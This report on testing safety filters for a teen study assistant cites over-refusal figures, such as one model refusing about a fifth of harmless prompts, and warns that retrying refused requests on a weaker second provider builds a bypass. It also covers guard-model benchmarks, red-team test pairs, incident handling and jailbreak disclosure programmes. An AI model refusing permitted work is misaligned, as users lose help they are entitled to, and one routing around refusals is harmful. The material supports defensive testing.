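| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 8% | 38% | 1% | 66% |
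| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 24% | 16% | 5% | 69% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 (8B) | 7% | 39% | 0% | 42% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (4B) | 11% | 16% | 0% | 48% |

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) comes from the makers of a competing guard, who had a reason to choose tests that suited their product. Still, the rates differ too much between the two test sets for a developer to rely on any single advertised rate. On the first set, Llama Guard 4 missed far fewer harmful items than its predecessor but flagged three times as many harmless ones. Nemotron 3.5 missed as few harmful items as Llama Guard 4 with less than half the false alarms, which suggests a better classifier and not just a different threshold.

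A newer version of a guard model isn't always better. *RealGuard* (2026) gives Llama Guard 3 a score of 68.8 for recognising harmful requests and Llama Guard 4 only 65.5. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flags that are correct, so a developer can't tell from them which kind of error to expect. *Exstill* (2026) also uses F1, and ranks Alibaba's Qwen3Guard above both Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard, an open guard model from OpenAI.

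Thresholds matter as much for these models as for the provider's filter. In *ExpGuard* (2026), a test on specialised subjects, Llama Guard 3 caught an average of 35.5% of harmful requests when set to flag 1% of harmless ones. Allowing it to flag 5% raised the average to 50.6%. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), HaloGuard's makers claim that their small request filter does much better, missing 9.5% of harmful requests and flagging 4.3% of harmless ones. At that 4.3% rate, the study assistant would still block about 8,600 harmless requests a day. The true number would probably be lower, because test sets contain more borderline questions than homework does.

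The study company mainly needs a filter that enforces its own rules, because no standard list of harms includes cocktail recipes. *TRACE* (2026) lists gpt-oss-safeguard among the guards that accept developer-defined categories, and Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard among those that don't. A developer can therefore give gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy for teenagers and test how well the model follows it.

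#### What to do with a flag

Suppose the company's filter catches 80% of bad answers and flags 1% of good ones. On an average day, up to two answers contain material that the provider forbids and 20 break the company's own rules. The filter would catch about 18 of these 22 and flag 2,000 harmless answers, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Blocking every flagged answer would make the assistant much worse and add very little protection.

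Staff couldn't read all the flagged answers either. At one minute each, 2,000 a day would take 33 hours. The company could have a stronger model check them again and send an employee only the 60 most worrying, which would take an hour to read. For the rest, it could ask the main model to rewrite the answer for a 13-year-old, so that after a false alarm the user would still get an answer, a few seconds later.

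A flag for human review protects a pupil only if someone reads it in time. One of Yang's judges often returned "review" instead of "block". Its miss rate was 1.4% if those cases counted as caught and 9.8% if they counted as missed. A company with nobody on duty at weekends should use the higher figure for those days.

### Testing without attack recipes

The company can test most of its own rules without special permission. Its provider allows cocktail recipes, so an employee who checks whether the assistant refuses them isn't trying to bypass the provider's safeguards. Before testing material that the provider forbids, the company should get the provider's written agreement on the account, dates, subjects and number of requests. It should also ask for a separate test account so that the tests don't count against the live product. It should leave tests about weapons to the provider, because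 its own staff couldn't judge the answers safely.

Employees can use established test sets instead of inventing harmful requests. JailbreakBench, for example, has 100 harmful requests with harmless counterparts. But a filter's makers may have trained it on the same public sets, in which case it may do well by recognising familiar examples. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes a stricter way to test classifiers, which draws on 18 collections with 105,000 samples and keeps whole collections out of the training data. A company that buys a finished filter usually can't control its training, but it can write some of its own test requests and keep them private.

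#### Pairs of harmful and harmless requests

Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar subject, so that it doesn't reward a model that refuses everything. For example, it pairs a request for a plan to repeat a crime with a request for a historical account of that crime. The benchmark covers weapons, terrorism and political violence, and criminal and financial activity. Experts wrote more than 1,000 harmful prompts, of which 500 are public.

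For each harmful prompt, the experts also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer gives usable help. Three language models answer these questions, and the majority decides. If two of five questions get a yes, the answer scores 40 for risk. The average over all prompts is the model's risk score, and a separate score gives the share of harmless prompts it refuses. Scale AI published these results, all for models that are now old:

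| Model | Risk score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42% |
| GPT-4o | 47.18 | 1.68% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score but refused about one in five harmless prompts. Many developers would prefer o3, which had a slightly higher risk score but refused about a third as many.

The study company can write pairs for its own rules. For example, one pupil asks how to play a drinking game and another asks how alcohol damages the liver. The assistant should refuse the first and answer the second, and a teacher can mark both answers without knowing about jailbreaks.

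#### How many requests are enough?

Suppose the company tests 200 such pairs. The assistant wrongly answers 10 of the requests it should refuse and wrongly refuses 6 of the others. The measured rates are 5% and 3%, but with samples this small, the true rates could plausibly be from 2.7% to 9.0% and from 1.4% to 6.4% (95% confidence intervals). A report should therefore give the counts as well as the percentages. It should also give the date and the versions of the model and filter.

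Even if none of 100 harmful requests gets through, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 requests without a miss. Because the harmless requests in the pairs are deliberately borderline, the company should also replay ordinary homework questions. If the assistant answers all of 3,000 such questions, the false positive rate is probably below 0.1%, which could still mean 200 blocked questions a day.

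The test should count harmful answers that reach the user, not blocked prompts. In one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, with an older Llama model, a safeguard blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but hardly reduced the number of successful attacks, because the model would have refused most of the blocked prompts anyway.

#### Testing again after a change

The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the filter or the system prompt. It should also run a shorter version every week, since the provider can make changes without notice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of test cases and received answers from Opus 4.8 in 50. In 36 of those, the only sign of the substitution was the model name recorded with each response. The substitutions affected 79% of the cases that called for a block in one of his three collections but only 32% in another. A developer who didn't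 log the model name could have mistaken a change of model for a change in the filter.

Small changes in test method can affect results as much as a new model can. Yang tested Claude Sonnet, recorded as the same version each time, under two sets of conditions with differences including batch size and instructions. It wrongly blocked 6 of 379 harmless actions under one set and 76 under the other. The company should therefore use the same requests, settings and grading each time. It should also repeat each request several times, because Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 6.3% of responses differed when they reran identical prompts, even with random word choice switched off.

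### When someone finds a bypass

If a parent emails the company a screenshot of a sexually explicit answer, the safeguarding lead first finds out whether the pupil is all right. An engineer then saves the evidence before anyone changes the system: the whole conversation, the time, the pupil's code, the response ID, the model name, the system prompt version and the filter's scores. If the material might be illegal, the company needs legal advice before it copies or sends anything.

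Next, the engineer limits the damage, perhaps by turning off access to web pages if the text came from one. Nobody should keep trying variations on the live product, because the provider would see only a series of violations. The engineer can search the logs to find out whether other pupils received similar answers. The company tells the parents of those affected what happened, without repeating the wording that caused it. Finally, it adds a safe version of the case to its tests, along with a similar harmless case to check that the fix doesn't block ordinary questions.

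A developer should tell the provider about a bypass soon, since the provider may delete its copy of the exchange after 30 days. The developer should start with its account contact or the provider's support channel and ask for a secure way to send the details. If the failure was in the developer's own rules, the provider may have nothing to fix.

#### What bounty programmes offer

A bounty programme pays people who report flaws. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing in August 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks admit only approved applicants. Anyone else, including a researcher who won't sign the non-disclosure agreement, has no safe official way to report a flaw related to these risks.

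Anthropic handles cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 more openly. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement and can publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, but Anthropic does not pay for reports. Google points people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, but found no way to describe a jailbreak method and received no acknowledgement of their report. Meta excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme.

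Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly that jailbreaks stay secret for too long. Software researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months while the company fixed it, and could warn other affected companies in the meantime. Anthropic's bounty agreement keeps even fixed jailbreaks secret unless Anthropic consents to disclosure. Researchers also take a legal risk, because probing for harmful output can break a provider's rules, and the usual promises not to take legal action against honest researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a working method before the fix would help criminals. They want agreements that keep the prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe the problem in general terms after it is fixed.

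This argument for reform comes from people who test models, and providers might reply that even a general description helps attackers. Developers should still be careful, because a company that reports its own incident through a bounty programme might find that it has agreed not to discuss the incident with the schools that buy its product. The company should read the agreement first, or report the problem as a customer.

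An independent reporting route is also beginning to emerge. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. This route still depends on providers choosing to respond.

#### The privacy cost of logs

This investigation requires logs, but keeping the study assistant's logs also creates risks. In 30 days they would hold six million requests from teenagers, some about illness, sex or trouble at home. A thief who copied them could do more harm than most of the bypasses they are used to investigate. Pupils who think a teacher might read their questions may also stop asking the most important ones.

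The company can keep different records for different periods. It might delete ordinary conversations after 30 days but keep the time, pupil's code, model name and refusal category for a year, which is enough to notice trends. It would keep conversations connected with an incident for longer, in a separate store that only two employees can open. But a parent who complains after six weeks may get no explanation, because the conversation has been deleted. Before pupils and parents sign up, the company should tell them how long it keeps each kind of record and who can read it.

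### A second model that doesn't become a bypass

The company also needs a fallback for when its model becomes unavailable. Another model from the same provider would have been enough when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, but it would not help if the provider suspended the company's account. To keep operating through a suspension, the company needs a contract with a second provider, whose filters may be much weaker.

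The most dangerous mistake is to send every request the first model refuses to the second, because this builds a bypass into the product. Suppose the first provider's filter misses 5% of harmful requests and the second provider's misses 20%. A harmful request then succeeds if either filter misses it. If the filters' errors are independent, that happens 24% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.80), and even if they aren't, the rate can't be below 20%. Anthropic's fallback also retries refused requests, but on models that Anthropic recommends for the purpose. The software should switch to another provider only during outages and treat a refusal as final.

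The company should run the same paired tests on the second model before it is needed, with the company's system prompt and filter in place. If the second model answers 15 of the 200 requests it should refuse and the first answers 10, the difference may be chance. If the second model answers 60, the safeguarding lead might offer a reduced service during an outage, with practice questions that teachers have already checked and no open-ended conversation. That would disappoint a pupil the night before an exam, but she could still revise with the questions.

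The second provider will also receive pupils' questions, so its data terms have to match what the company has promised parents. An employee should practise switching providers on a quiet day each term, because an expired API key is much easier to replace then than during an outage in exam week.
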